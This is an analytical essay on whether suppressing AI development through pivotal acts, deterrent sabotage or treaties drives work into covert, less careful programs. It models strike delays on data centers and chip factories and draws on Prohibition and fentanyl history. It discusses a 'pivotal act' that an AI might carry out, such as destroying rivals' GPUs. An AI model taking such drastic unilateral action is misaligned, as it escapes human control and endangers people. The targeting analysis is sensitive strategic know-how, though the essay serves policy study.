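# Whether Suppressing AI Development Drives It into Covert and Less Careful Programs

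## Why partial suppression of AI development could backfire

Partial suppression of AI development means destroying, sabotaging or banning some AI projects while others survive, or while the owners of the suppressed projects can still rebuild them. Several proposals for averting a catastrophe from advanced AI would amount to partial suppression if they went less well than their supporters hope. The standing worry is displacement, in which the suppressed work continues elsewhere, in another form or under other people. Some of it might move into covert programs, whose owners hide their existence or true purpose from outsiders. If those owners also took fewer precautions, a campaign against dangerous AI could leave the world worse off than no campaign. Governments have faced versions of this problem when banning alcohol, trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and outlawing biological weapons.

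### What frontier development needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Developers build them from compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing capacity for training and running models, mostly specialised chips in data centers. In training, the chips adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its data well. Algorithms are the methods for doing this efficiently. Developers then refine the trained model for particular tasks and let it use more computation on each answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later steps.

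Compute is the largest cost in AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on compute, or 70%. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares calculated from published accounts for parts of the same year are 57% and 62%, compared with 15% and 23% for staff. The chip supply chain is also narrow. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that a few American companies led by Nvidia do most of the design, while specialised plants manufacture the chips and depend on equipment makers such as ASML. Among the buyers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. One of them, OpenAI, had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

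This makes compute the natural target for anyone who wants to stop AI development. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to replace. When Epoch AI assessed how the war in Iran might affect AI, it focused on chips and data centers because compute is the main physical input and the war was far less likely to disrupt labor or data.

Knowledge is harder to attack than hardware, because a missile that destroys a data center leaves published methods intact and usually spares most of the engineers. Capabilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* put the gap between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability at less than a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) found in October that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. The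 top labs also use only part of the world's AI compute, so shutting them down would leave much of it running.

The two kinds of input are not fully separate, though. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A developer that loses its chips therefore keeps its existing methods but loses much of its ability to find new ones.

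### Three forms of suppression

People who want to stop frontier AI development by force or law usually fear either that developers will lose control of a system more capable than themselves, or that a rival state will use such a system to dominate everyone else. The three best-known proposals differ in who would stop development and on what authority.

The most extreme response is a "pivotal act", one very large action that prevents everybody else from building an uncontrolled AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, set out the case for it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot simply decide against building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), because GPUs, the chips used to build it, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer could destroy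 the world, five others will be able to. In his view, restraint by all the big players would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He concludes that whoever first has a powerful AI under control must use it to carry out a pivotal act. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", using tiny machines that hunt the chips down. He does not advocate burning GPUs, and offers the example as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

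In this section, a pivotal act is a single decisive action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Its proponents usually imagine an AI carrying it out. The term has also been used more broadly. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), started with actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that decisively settle a win or drastically raise the odds of one, which could include speeding up human researchers and need not involve stopping anybody. Both the broad and narrow senses set a demanding standard. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which represent superintelligences, and a card that makes the dealing 1% slower does not count as pivotal. An attempt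 to burn all GPUs that missed a tenth of them, or left the factories standing, would be extremely violent but still only partial suppression.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which doubts that states could see enough of one another's progress, explains that a state that detects a rival making significant progress towards superintelligence disables the project by cyberattack, missile or other military means. Because each side expects this of the other, neither makes the attempt. If deterrence fails and a state does strike, the suppression is almost inevitably partial, because the attacker's own AI program is untouched and the target keeps its trained people, its methods and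 any hardware the attack missed. The target's government also now has a grievance.

Most of those bound by a negotiated halt would have consented to it, unlike the targets of a strike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* is a draft agreement that would leave large data centers in place and in private hands, while inspectors check that nobody uses them for forbidden AI work. It expects the largest sites to be located within days or weeks and the smallest to be much harder to find. The agreement would still need enforcement against states that refuse to join, members that cheat, and private groups with enough chips to be a concern.

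### Whether the threat itself makes rivals reckless

Other developers may react to a plan for stopping them long before anyone carries it out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made this central to his objection to pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees with their supporters that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects carry on after the first safe one, some project will probably build an unsafe one. But he rejects the conclusion that a lab should therefore plan to destroy its competitors' hardware.

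Critch argues that a lab planning a pivotal act turns its relations with other labs into a winner-takes-all contest, because the losers would have no influence over the future and no chance to apply their own ideas about safety. As staff change jobs, other labs learn that someone is prepared to invade their property, and they may fear for their physical safety as well. He expects both pressures to increase desperation and risk-taking and to reduce safety. He also expects staff at the lab with the plan to feel pressed to use a powerful system quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he wrote that a lab intent on burning the world's GPUs would drive others to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own.

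Critch thinks humanity should have ways of disabling hardware by force in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the people planning them. He would instead spread the work over several states and companies, each installing a part. For example, he imagines a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down machines running rogue AI. He expects this approach to cause less alarm because the changes would be piecemeal and made by many parties.

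Yudkowsky replied in the comments under the second post that the alternative sounds gentle only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused to submit theirs. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary.

That objection is fair, but it does not answer Critch's prediction about frightened rivals. If the shared version also needs coercion against holdouts, then the holdouts have the same reasons to hurry and hide that Critch attributes to competing labs, and the worry applies to treaties and sabotage as well as to pivotal acts. The degree may still differ a great deal, since a company that expects an inspector has less to fear than one that expects to lose every chip it owns. Both men argue from incentives, and neither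 offers evidence of how developers behave under threat.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* formalizes part of the incentive argument as a game between two equally capable developers, each deciding whether to race. Racing ends in catastrophe with some probability. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both developers, and the status quo is worth 0. The first to build a friendly AI gets a higher payoff than the other. In the first version of the game, the developers face the risk only once because the winner immediately takes control of all other AI development, which is in effect a pivotal act.

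Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 60% and the payoffs are −1 for catastrophe, 1 for winning and 0 for losing. A developer that races alone can expect −0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, which is worse than the status quo, so neither developer has reason to start. If one believes the other is already racing, however, holding back is worth −0.6, while joining is worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4. Joining is better because the second racer gains an even chance of winning and adds no danger. Without the pivotal act, each project would carry its own 60% risk. Joining would then cut the chance of survival from 40% to 16%, for an expected value of −0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = −0.76, and holding back would be better. So in this game, a credible plan to shut everyone else down removes a developer's reason for restraint if it suspects that a rival has begun. The game cannot show that racing makes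 developers careless, because the chance of catastrophe is fixed.

### The argument in five premises

The backfire argument goes further than Critch's because it also covers what happens after somebody has acted against AI developers, when the surviving developers have proof of hostile intent rather than a rumour. It has five premises.

1. Enforcement is incomplete. Some projects survive, or their owners rebuild them.
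2. The survivors are more hidden than the projects that enforcement removed.
3. They keep going, or try harder.
4. They are less careful than developers would otherwise have been.
5. They get far enough to matter. A hidden program that never reaches a dangerous capability is a nuisance and a waste of money.

Evidence for one of these premises does not support the others. A government might respond to an attack with an intense, secret effort that fails for lack of chips, or a hidden program might succeed but be run by cautious people. Secrecy is the only premise the argument does not strictly need, since a reckless program operating openly would also be dangerous. The argument includes it because hiding a program makes it harder for outsiders to criticise its safety work and for enforcers to return and finish shutting it down. The sections below test the premises in this order.

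The survivors could end up more secretive or less careful as a group in two ways. They may change their behaviour, as Critch expects, or there may be a selection effect, in which enforcement changes the mix of survivors by removing some kinds of actor more often than others. For example, if eight of ten labs are open and careful and two are secretive and careless, a ban that closes seven of the open labs leaves three labs in total. The careless share rises from a fifth to two thirds even though no lab has changed its behaviour.

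### Measuring the danger

Suppression has backfired if the danger is higher after it than before. A simple measure of the danger over a given period is the chance that some program reaches a dangerous capability, multiplied by the chance that it then goes wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Some program reaches dangerous capability | It then goes wrong | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
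| Before suppression | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| After weaker suppression | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| After stronger suppression | 20% | 50% | 10% |

In both of the later rows, the surviving programs are two and a half times as likely to go wrong as before. The weaker campaign halves the chance that anyone succeeds, which is not enough to offset the added carelessness, so the overall risk rises. The stronger campaign cuts that chance to a third of its original level, which lowers the overall risk even though the remaining programs are as careless as under the weaker campaign. The overall risk is unchanged when the chance of success is 24%. Suppression backfires only if carelessness rises by a larger factor than the chance of success falls. Even strong evidence that covert programs are careless therefore does not establish a backfire without an estimate of how much less likely they are to succeed.

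The rule bears on the disagreement between Critch and Yudkowsky because it makes the effect of suppression depend on how dangerous AI development already is. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the higher the initial risk, the smaller the factor by which carelessness can multiply it. If an unsuppressed program has a 20% chance of going wrong, suppression can make that at most five times higher. If the chance is already 80%, it can rise by a factor of only 1.25, and any measure that lowers the chance of success by more than a fifth reduces the danger, however reckless the remaining programs are. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful AI built with present methods is roughly certain to kill everybody. On that view, recklessness can add almost nothing to the danger, and even a modest delay is a gain. People who think today's leading developers would probably manage safely if left alone have the most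 reason to fear a backfire.

The selection effect also looks different by this measure. In the example of the ten labs, the ban made the average surviving lab far more careless, but the number of careless labs stayed at two. If each lab is a separate hazard, closing the careful ones cannot have made those two more dangerous. It can do so if the careful labs would have reached powerful AI first and used it to protect everyone, or if the careless labs pick up the chips and staff that the others leave behind. Otherwise, the world can be safer even though the remaining labs are more careless on average.

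Whether suppression backfires also depends on the length of the period considered. Suppose that over twenty years the chance of some program succeeding would be 90% without suppression and 81% with it, because most of what the campaign destroys comes back (these figures too are invented). The chance of success would fall by a factor of only 1.11, so suppression would backfire if the chance of going wrong rose from 20% to a little over 22%. Over the first five years, the same campaign might have cut the chance of success by a factor of ten, and no amount of carelessness could have outweighed that.

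## Estimating what is destroyed and how fast it is rebuilt

How long suppression reduces the danger depends on how much of an AI program it destroys and how soon the owners replace the loss. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates both for military strikes on American and Chinese compute. Its author built it because nobody knew how much such strikes would achieve, and critics of MAIM had mostly argued about whether states would dare to carry them out. The model estimates that strikes would delay a government determined to continue by roughly one to five years.

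### How the strike model works

The model starts with a goal, such as superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work), and an assumption about how much "effective compute" a developer needs to train it. Effective compute combines the quantity of chips with the efficiency of the algorithms running on them. If researchers learn to train an equally good system with half the calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

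The author then projects how much compute the United States and China will have, using an existing forecast of worldwide growth and data on the largest chip clusters. The author estimates China's present share of world compute at about 14% and lowers it to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming that the United States will have partly closed the routes, including smuggling, by which Chinese developers get foreign chips. The last input is a model of software progress, in which algorithms improve faster when developers have more compute, because they can run more experiments and use more AI systems for research. A strike removes some of the projected compute, which also slows the improvement of algorithms. The delay is how much later the country reaches the goal with the strike than without it.

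In the minimal scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the factories that supply them with chips. In the medium scenario, it hits both in a single campaign. In the maximal scenario, it destroys 90% of the target's compute, then keeps destroying 90% of whatever new compute comes online each month.

Attacking data centers alone delays superintelligence very little, even if the attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute. Attacking factories alone produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Attacking both adds little to the peak, but the campaign remains effective if it starts later. The maximal scenario works much better than the others because the target loses chips at two stages. If the attacks on factories and on new data centers each remove 90% of the chips that reach that stage, only 1% of the planned additions survive. But in every scenario, an attack in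 the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years at most.

Even the smaller campaigns would be large military operations. The author expects most of a country's compute to remain in a few dozen places, and estimates several dozen targets in total, including the factories. A single site may have several buildings and grid connections that the attacker has to hit separately. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months. Such a campaign would be harder for China than for the United States, because China has more targets to destroy and less ability to strike overseas. China would also damage its own chip supply by attacking factories that serve both countries.

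### Why a 90% loss fades

Most of the compute that will exist in two years has not been built yet, so losing 90% of a country's current stock would be less crippling than if that stock were fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of new chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has been growing at a similar pace, 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate.

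Suppose a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and it has 1 unit when the attack comes. Without the attack, it would have 2.5 units a year later, of which 1.5 would be new. The attack leaves it with 0.1. If the planned 1.5 units still arrive, it ends the year with 1.6 units, well above what it had before the attack. It would otherwise have reached 1.6 about halfway through the year, so it is about six months behind. After two years it has 5.35 units instead of 6.25 and is two months behind.

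On the day of the attack, the same country's compute falls to its level of two and a half years earlier. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how near the country was to its goal. The table gives the delay for two projects, one that needs ten times the country's present compute and is about two and a half years away, and one that needs 1.2 times and is about ten weeks away. An attack on data centers destroys 90% of existing chips, while an attack on factories cuts all later additions by 90%. The two compute thresholds are invented, and the calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms.

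| Compute the project needs | Delay from attacking data centers | Delay from attacking factories | Delay from attacking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the present stock | 1 month | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 times the present stock | 7 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |

This rough arithmetic reproduces the pattern in the strike model. Factory attacks are most effective when the target still has most of its chips to buy, and they have no effect once it has installed all the chips it needs. Attacks on data centers are almost useless early on but become more effective as the project nears its goal. Attacking both leaves the target with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had at every later date, so the delay is the same whenever the attack comes. In the strike model, the combined delay eventually shrinks, but more slowly than the delay from factory attacks alone. The table also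 overstates the effect of the attacks because it leaves out factory repairs.

Factories are attractive targets because there are so few of them. The strike model's author says that about ten plants at most make the most advanced chips or do the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the companies that supply their machines and memory escaped. An attacker might not have to hit every kind of plant. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

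A government would have to attack chip factories years before anyone had built a dangerous AI system, based on forecasts, and doing so would wreck the supply of chips to most of the world's industry. If it waited until frightening AI systems had convinced it that the danger was real, the target would already have many of the chips it needed.

### Who pays for the rebuilding

Each of these delays assumes that the attacked country sticks to its construction plans. The author acknowledges this and expects that real strikes would scare off private money, since few investors or insurers want to back a billion-dollar building that a foreign air force has targeted. The model's results therefore apply to a country whose government steps in and spends whatever is needed to keep the original schedule.

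If the attack also halves the additions, the country in the example has 0.85 units after a year instead of 1.6, and it is 14 months behind instead of six. The lag eventually shrinks to about nine months but no further, because the country will always have about half the compute it would otherwise have had. Slower growth also lengthens the lag. If compute were growing by only 50% a year, a country that lost 90% of its chips and kept building as planned would be more than two years behind after one year.

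The bill would be very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that worldwide capital spending on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of American GDP, but cautioned that such growth might not continue. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put the peak cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP and that of the Apollo program at about 0.8%. A US government that took over even half of today's AI spending would be devoting nearly twice Apollo's peak share to it, possibly while fighting a war. It might do so if it believed that its survival was at stake, and the same belief would lead a rival to attack in the first place. If a government would not pay this much, the delays would be longer than the model's.

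Two other assumptions may skew the estimated delay, one making it too short and the other too long. The model assumes that AI systems speed up AI research, so that algorithms improve very quickly near the end and compensate for missing chips. Without that feedback, losing hardware would delay a country for longer. The model also lets the attacker destroy any chosen percentage of a country's compute, with little analysis of whether a real air force could do this to a nuclear power. An attack that aimed to destroy 90% but destroyed only 50% would cause a shorter delay than the headline estimates.

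### What happens if the state seizes the rest

A government can restore its leading project without rebuilding the whole industry by giving that project other people's chips. Suppose the leading project uses 25% of the country's compute. That figure is invented, but it is consistent with Berg and Ho's estimate that bringing American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. If an attack destroys half of the country's compute and the government assigns 90% of the remainder to the leading project, the project ends up with 45% of the original total, or 1.8 times what it had before the attack.

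The project ends up with less compute than it had before only if 90% of the surviving compute is less than 25% of the original total, which requires the attack to destroy more than 72%. After a 90% loss, the project would have 9% of the original total, a little over a third of its earlier holding. The result is the same whether or not the attacker hit the leading project's own data centers, since the government is redistributing all the surviving compute.

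The strike model applies the same 90% share to new chips as well as surviving ones. Seizure then nearly cancels the delay from the medium scenario. After the weaker attacks, which hit only the supply chain, seizure can leave the leading developer better off than if nobody had attacked. In the author's example, China blockades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow American AI, but frightens Washington into giving one lab more compute than it would otherwise have had.

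The model also assumes that the government stops the project from serving customers, who had been using 37% of the leading lab's compute. To keep the project from having more compute for research than before, the attack in the example now has to destroy over 82% of the compute. Customers' real share may be higher than 37%, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025.

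A government would have a lot of compute to seize. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The five largest users, all part of American companies, had about 6.1 million in total, so merging those five alone would have given the largest three and a half times its previous compute. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis put the world's operating total at around 16 million. Much of the remainder was used to serve cloud customers or to select advertisements and posts for social media, and a government at war could decide to do without some of that.

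Seizing 90% at once is still an extreme assumption. The surviving chips would be scattered across many sites, differ in design and have owners who object. Banks and hospitals would lose services they depend on. If the government could transfer only half of the surviving compute, the project would fall behind once the attack destroyed more than 50%. The Defense Production Act gives the United States a legal starting point, since it lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and they expect it could speed up the power supply for a national AI project. Taking chips from the companies that own them would be a much bigger step.

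This kind of concentration is a form of displacement. The attacker wanted less frontier AI development, but a government continues the work with chips that were previously used for something else. The model's author expects the military or the intelligence services to oversee it. The project doesn't need a secret site, so the attacker may be able to see exactly where the work has gone and still have made the leading project larger. However, the attack would not account for all of the change. In November 2024, without any attack on data centers, a US congressional commission recommended a government AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a government already heading that way would have concentrated some of the compute anyway.

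### What strikes leave untouched

Methods that survive a strike can make up for some of the lost hardware. A developer that loses half its chips but already knows a method that needs half the calculations can still train the system it had planned. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which weighs MAIM against an outright race, adds that some advances in AI do not depend on large clusters in particular places, and that it is hard to see how sabotage would stop them.

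Trained models are also easier to save than the machines that produced them. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a present-day model is a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and that a rival may be able to steal it. The owner can likewise keep copies in several countries. A developer with a copy and some surviving chips can go on using and refining its best model the week after an attack, and use it for research, without repeating the long training run. An attack would permanently destroy a model only if it was still in training and its latest saved version was in the building that was destroyed.

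In the strike model, the attacker destroys only compute, and all the researchers are still there to use what the government gives them. A campaign that killed or intimidated researchers would have different consequences. The author mentions that states might attack things other than compute if they found the delays too short.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing to other organisations, and banking, payment and consumer services in the region failed. RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

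RUSI thinks Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf states, disrupt ordinary life and perhaps learn whether the sites supported American or Israeli forces. An Iranian news agency afterwards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the premises of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. The case shows how much damage a few drones can do to a data center and how long it lasts. But Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI, so the case cannot show how a state would respond to an attack on its AI program.

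The outage lasted longer than a simple repair schedule would suggest. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS gave up on repairing part of the damage in September, about six months after the strikes. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers meant to fail independently of one another. It said it could not restore access to anything held only in one of its three UAE zones. In Bahrain, the damage spanned several zones and had in effect taken the whole region offline. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) also describes the affected sites as still offline after a full assessment.

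Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost their data permanently. An AI developer's stored model weights survive a strike only if someone has put a copy out of range, and the damage in Bahrain shows that a copy in another zone of the same region may not be far enough away.

In the worked example, a country that lost 90% of its compute would be back to about two thirds of its original level after six months. AWS had restored none of what it lost in the worst-hit places, but this is weak evidence against fast rebuilding because AWS had little reason to rebuild there. Haranas reports that the company planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and it could spend that money in safer countries. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026)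 reports that AWS customers had to shift their work to other regions. The activity largely continued elsewhere. A government whose own territory is under attack has fewer places to move its AI program, which would suffer more than Amazon's business did if foreign hosts refused to take it in.

### Dispersal, hardening and going underground

Soon after the strikes, AWS advised customers to move their work out of the conflict area. Six months later, it was telling them to leave the damaged sites and offering no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The same article reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers.

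Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, written two days after the strikes, reports that shortly before the war a few companies had begun building data centers in underground bunkers designed to withstand nuclear attack. Many more were protecting ordinary buildings against car bombs and intruders with blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, vehicle barriers and guards. A security consultant told Jones that missiles had not been the top priority.

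Much of the rest is advice and prediction. The same consultant expected governments to impose minimum security standards and audits. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centers as increasingly attractive targets for sabotage and military attack. RUSI urges governments to identify which data centers their essential services depend on, and to decide whether to require physical protection for those owned by foreign companies. It also notes that the European Union, Britain and the United States already regulate data centers as critical or essential infrastructure. That gives officials a legal basis for demanding protection, but regulation alone does not protect the sites from drones.

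The figures Jones reports suggest that time is a bigger obstacle than money to building data centers underground. The owner of an American bunker company, who has a commercial interest in the matter, put the cost of building underground at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost above ground. A shelter for an average data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers, which is little compared with what the large cloud companies spend. He expected an underground site to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for a normal one. Buried sites are also harder to cool, maintain and extend.

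A government rebuilding after an attack would therefore have to choose between speed and protection. If it refused to install any chips above ground, the country in the worked example would be left with its surviving tenth for more than three years, and the attacker would gain about as much time as in the strike model's most destructive scenarios. If it rebuilt in the open, it could recover much faster, but the attacker could find the new sites and strike again. Dispersal across many ordinary buildings is quicker than digging, but it only spreads the risk. Protection could also change what the attacker does next. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one would have only missiles left to threaten it with.

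## Working out who survives, from the record of prohibition

A strike or a ban is more likely to stop some AI projects than others, so the danger afterwards depends on whose projects survive as well as on how many chips are gone. Nobody has yet suppressed AI development on a large enough scale to show who survives. The longest record of partial suppression comes from government attempts to stop people making and selling alcohol and drugs.

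### How enforcement changes the mix

Enforcers find the visible projects first. A company that publishes its research, rents space in a known data center and advertises for customers is much easier to locate than a program inside an intelligence agency's own buildings. Law-abiding developers also stop early, often before any inspection, because they have shareholders, insurers and reputations to lose. Both processes select for secretive projects.

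The survivors may also learn to hide. They can see which projects the enforcers caught and avoid the same mistakes. Unlike selection, learning can turn an open project into a secretive one.

Suppose there are ten projects, seven open and three secretive, and a suppression campaign makes the open ones much less likely to survive.

| | Projects before | Chance that each survives | Expected survivors |
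|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Secretive | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Total | 10 | | 2.8 |
| Secretive share | 30% | | 75% |

The share of projects that are secretive rises from 30% to 75%, but their expected number falls from 3 to 2.1. Evidence that the mix of projects has worsened is therefore not evidence that the threat has grown.

The ratio of secretive to open projects after the campaign is the ratio before it, multiplied by how many times likelier a secretive project is to survive. Here the ratio starts at 3 to 7 and secretive projects are seven times as likely to survive, so it ends at 3 to 1. A campaign ten times as thorough would produce the same ratio, because only the relative chances of survival matter. If open projects survived 1% of the time and secretive ones 7%, secretive projects would still make up 75% of the expected survivors. But the expected number of secretive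 projects would be 0.21, and most of the time there would be none.

Selection can only remove projects, so the number of secretive projects can rise only if closed projects restart in secret or new secretive ones appear. In the example, the campaign closes 6.3 of the seven open projects on average. If one in seven of those restarted in secret, the expected number of secretive projects would return to three, and at any higher rate it would exceed the number before the campaign. One in seven is not a high rate, so the outcome depends heavily on how often suppliers who lose their business return in another form or lose their customers to someone who was already hiding.

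### Alcohol in the United States

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sales went unreported, so economists have had to infer how much people drank. In *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932), Warburton made separate estimates from sources of production, death rates and arrests for drunkenness. According to Mark Thornton, an economist who wrote a hostile history of the ban for the libertarian Cato Institute, Warburton found that Americans may have bought 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

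Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, found a larger fall using statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. They estimate that consumption dropped to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then climbed to 60–70% over the next several years. Consumption was almost the same just after repeal as just before, which may mean that the law was preventing very little drinking by the end. But repeal came during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend on alcohol, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

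Economists also disagree about how much of the fall the ban caused. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills 2004) compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, across American states. It found that national Prohibition reduced these rates by about 10–20%, while the states' own earlier bans had done very little. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) was more sceptical than in his work with Zwiebel, concluding that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. One explanation he gives is that alcohol may not have become much more expensive, because sellers who were already hiding from the police could also avoid taxes and regulations cheaply.

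Drinking probably fell, steeply at first, and the ban was probably part of the reason. That is notable because amateurs could make alcohol at home. A 70% drop followed by several years of partial recovery would be worth having for someone who only wants to gain time.

Prohibition also changed the mix of drinks. Before it, Americans spent about as much on beer as on spirits. Thornton writes that almost all the alcohol produced under the ban was spirits or fortified wine. Retail prices collected by the economist Irving Fisher, a leading supporter of Prohibition, rose by more than 700% for beer but only 270% for spirits.

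Beer lost out because it is bulky. Suppose it costs a bootlegger $1 to hide and move a litre of any drink. A litre of pure alcohol takes up 20 litres as 5% beer but only 2.5 litres as 40% whiskey. Hiding and moving that alcohol therefore adds $20 to its cost as beer and $2.50 as whiskey, so a drinker who mainly wants the alcohol has a good reason to switch to whiskey.

Thornton also concludes that Americans drank more spirits in absolute terms than before the ban. If so, this was more than a selection effect. In the example of the ten projects, the secretive ones became a larger share of a smaller total, but their number fell. The whiskey trade, by contrast, grew because beer drinkers spent their money on whiskey instead.

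Thornton puts the strength of Prohibition-era drinks at 150% or more of the usual level, an increase of at least 50%. Later writers have sometimes turned this into an increase of 150%, as Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) does.

The alcohol was also more likely to be poisonous. Thornton quotes a national count of 4,154 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1925, compared with 1,064 in 1920. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) uses the fact that American cities did not all become legally "wet" at once after 1933. Where repeal took effect, the death rate from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisoning, fell by 11.6%. Careless bootleggers were only partly to blame for the poisonings, because the government required manufacturers to put dangerous additives in industrial alcohol, and some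 of that alcohol ended up in drinks.

### The iron law of prohibition and fentanyl

In a 1986 essay about crack cocaine, Richard Cowan, who later ran an American campaign for legal cannabis, generalized the shift to spirits into an "iron law of prohibition": "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." The public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis applied it to opioids in 2017. According to Undark, they argued that crackdowns had moved American users from prescription painkillers to heroin, and then to fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid. One researcher estimated that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would have fitted into about ten industrial barrels.

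Fentanyl has largely replaced heroin in some places. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* reports that toxicologists in British Columbia have detected fentanyl in over 85% of people killed by drug poisoning since 2018, and describes this as a prime example of the iron law of prohibition.

Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor, thinks the iron law of prohibition has no empirical foundation. Cannabis grew stronger in the United States while many states were legalising it, and wine also became stronger without a ban. The high-dose painkillers of the 1990s were legal products. Heroin was illegal before and after fentanyl replaced it, so prohibition by itself cannot explain the timing. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that much of the fentanyl entering the country comes in 120-milligram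 pills that contain only about two milligrams of the drug. If Mexican traffickers cared so much about bulk, he argues, they would press the pills on the American side of the border.

Fentanyl's rise has other explanations. According to Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion*, a RAND Corporation report stressed new methods of synthesis, cheap international shipping and online sales. Fentanyl also needs no poppy fields and costs less to make than heroin. Brookings (2024) adds that synthetic drugs are hard to detect and that their makers can choose among many substitute ingredients. Low cost would attract suppliers under any legal regime, but being hard to detect makes a drug more profitable only because the police are looking for it.

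Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, dislikes the term "iron law" and finds it too simple, but thinks it describes something that tends to happen. Beletsky himself has said it is not ironclad. A defensible version of the law is that suppliers prefer products that are easy to hide when hiding is a large part of their costs. How far they can act on that preference depends on the available technology, and a new synthesis method can change a market more than a change in policing does.

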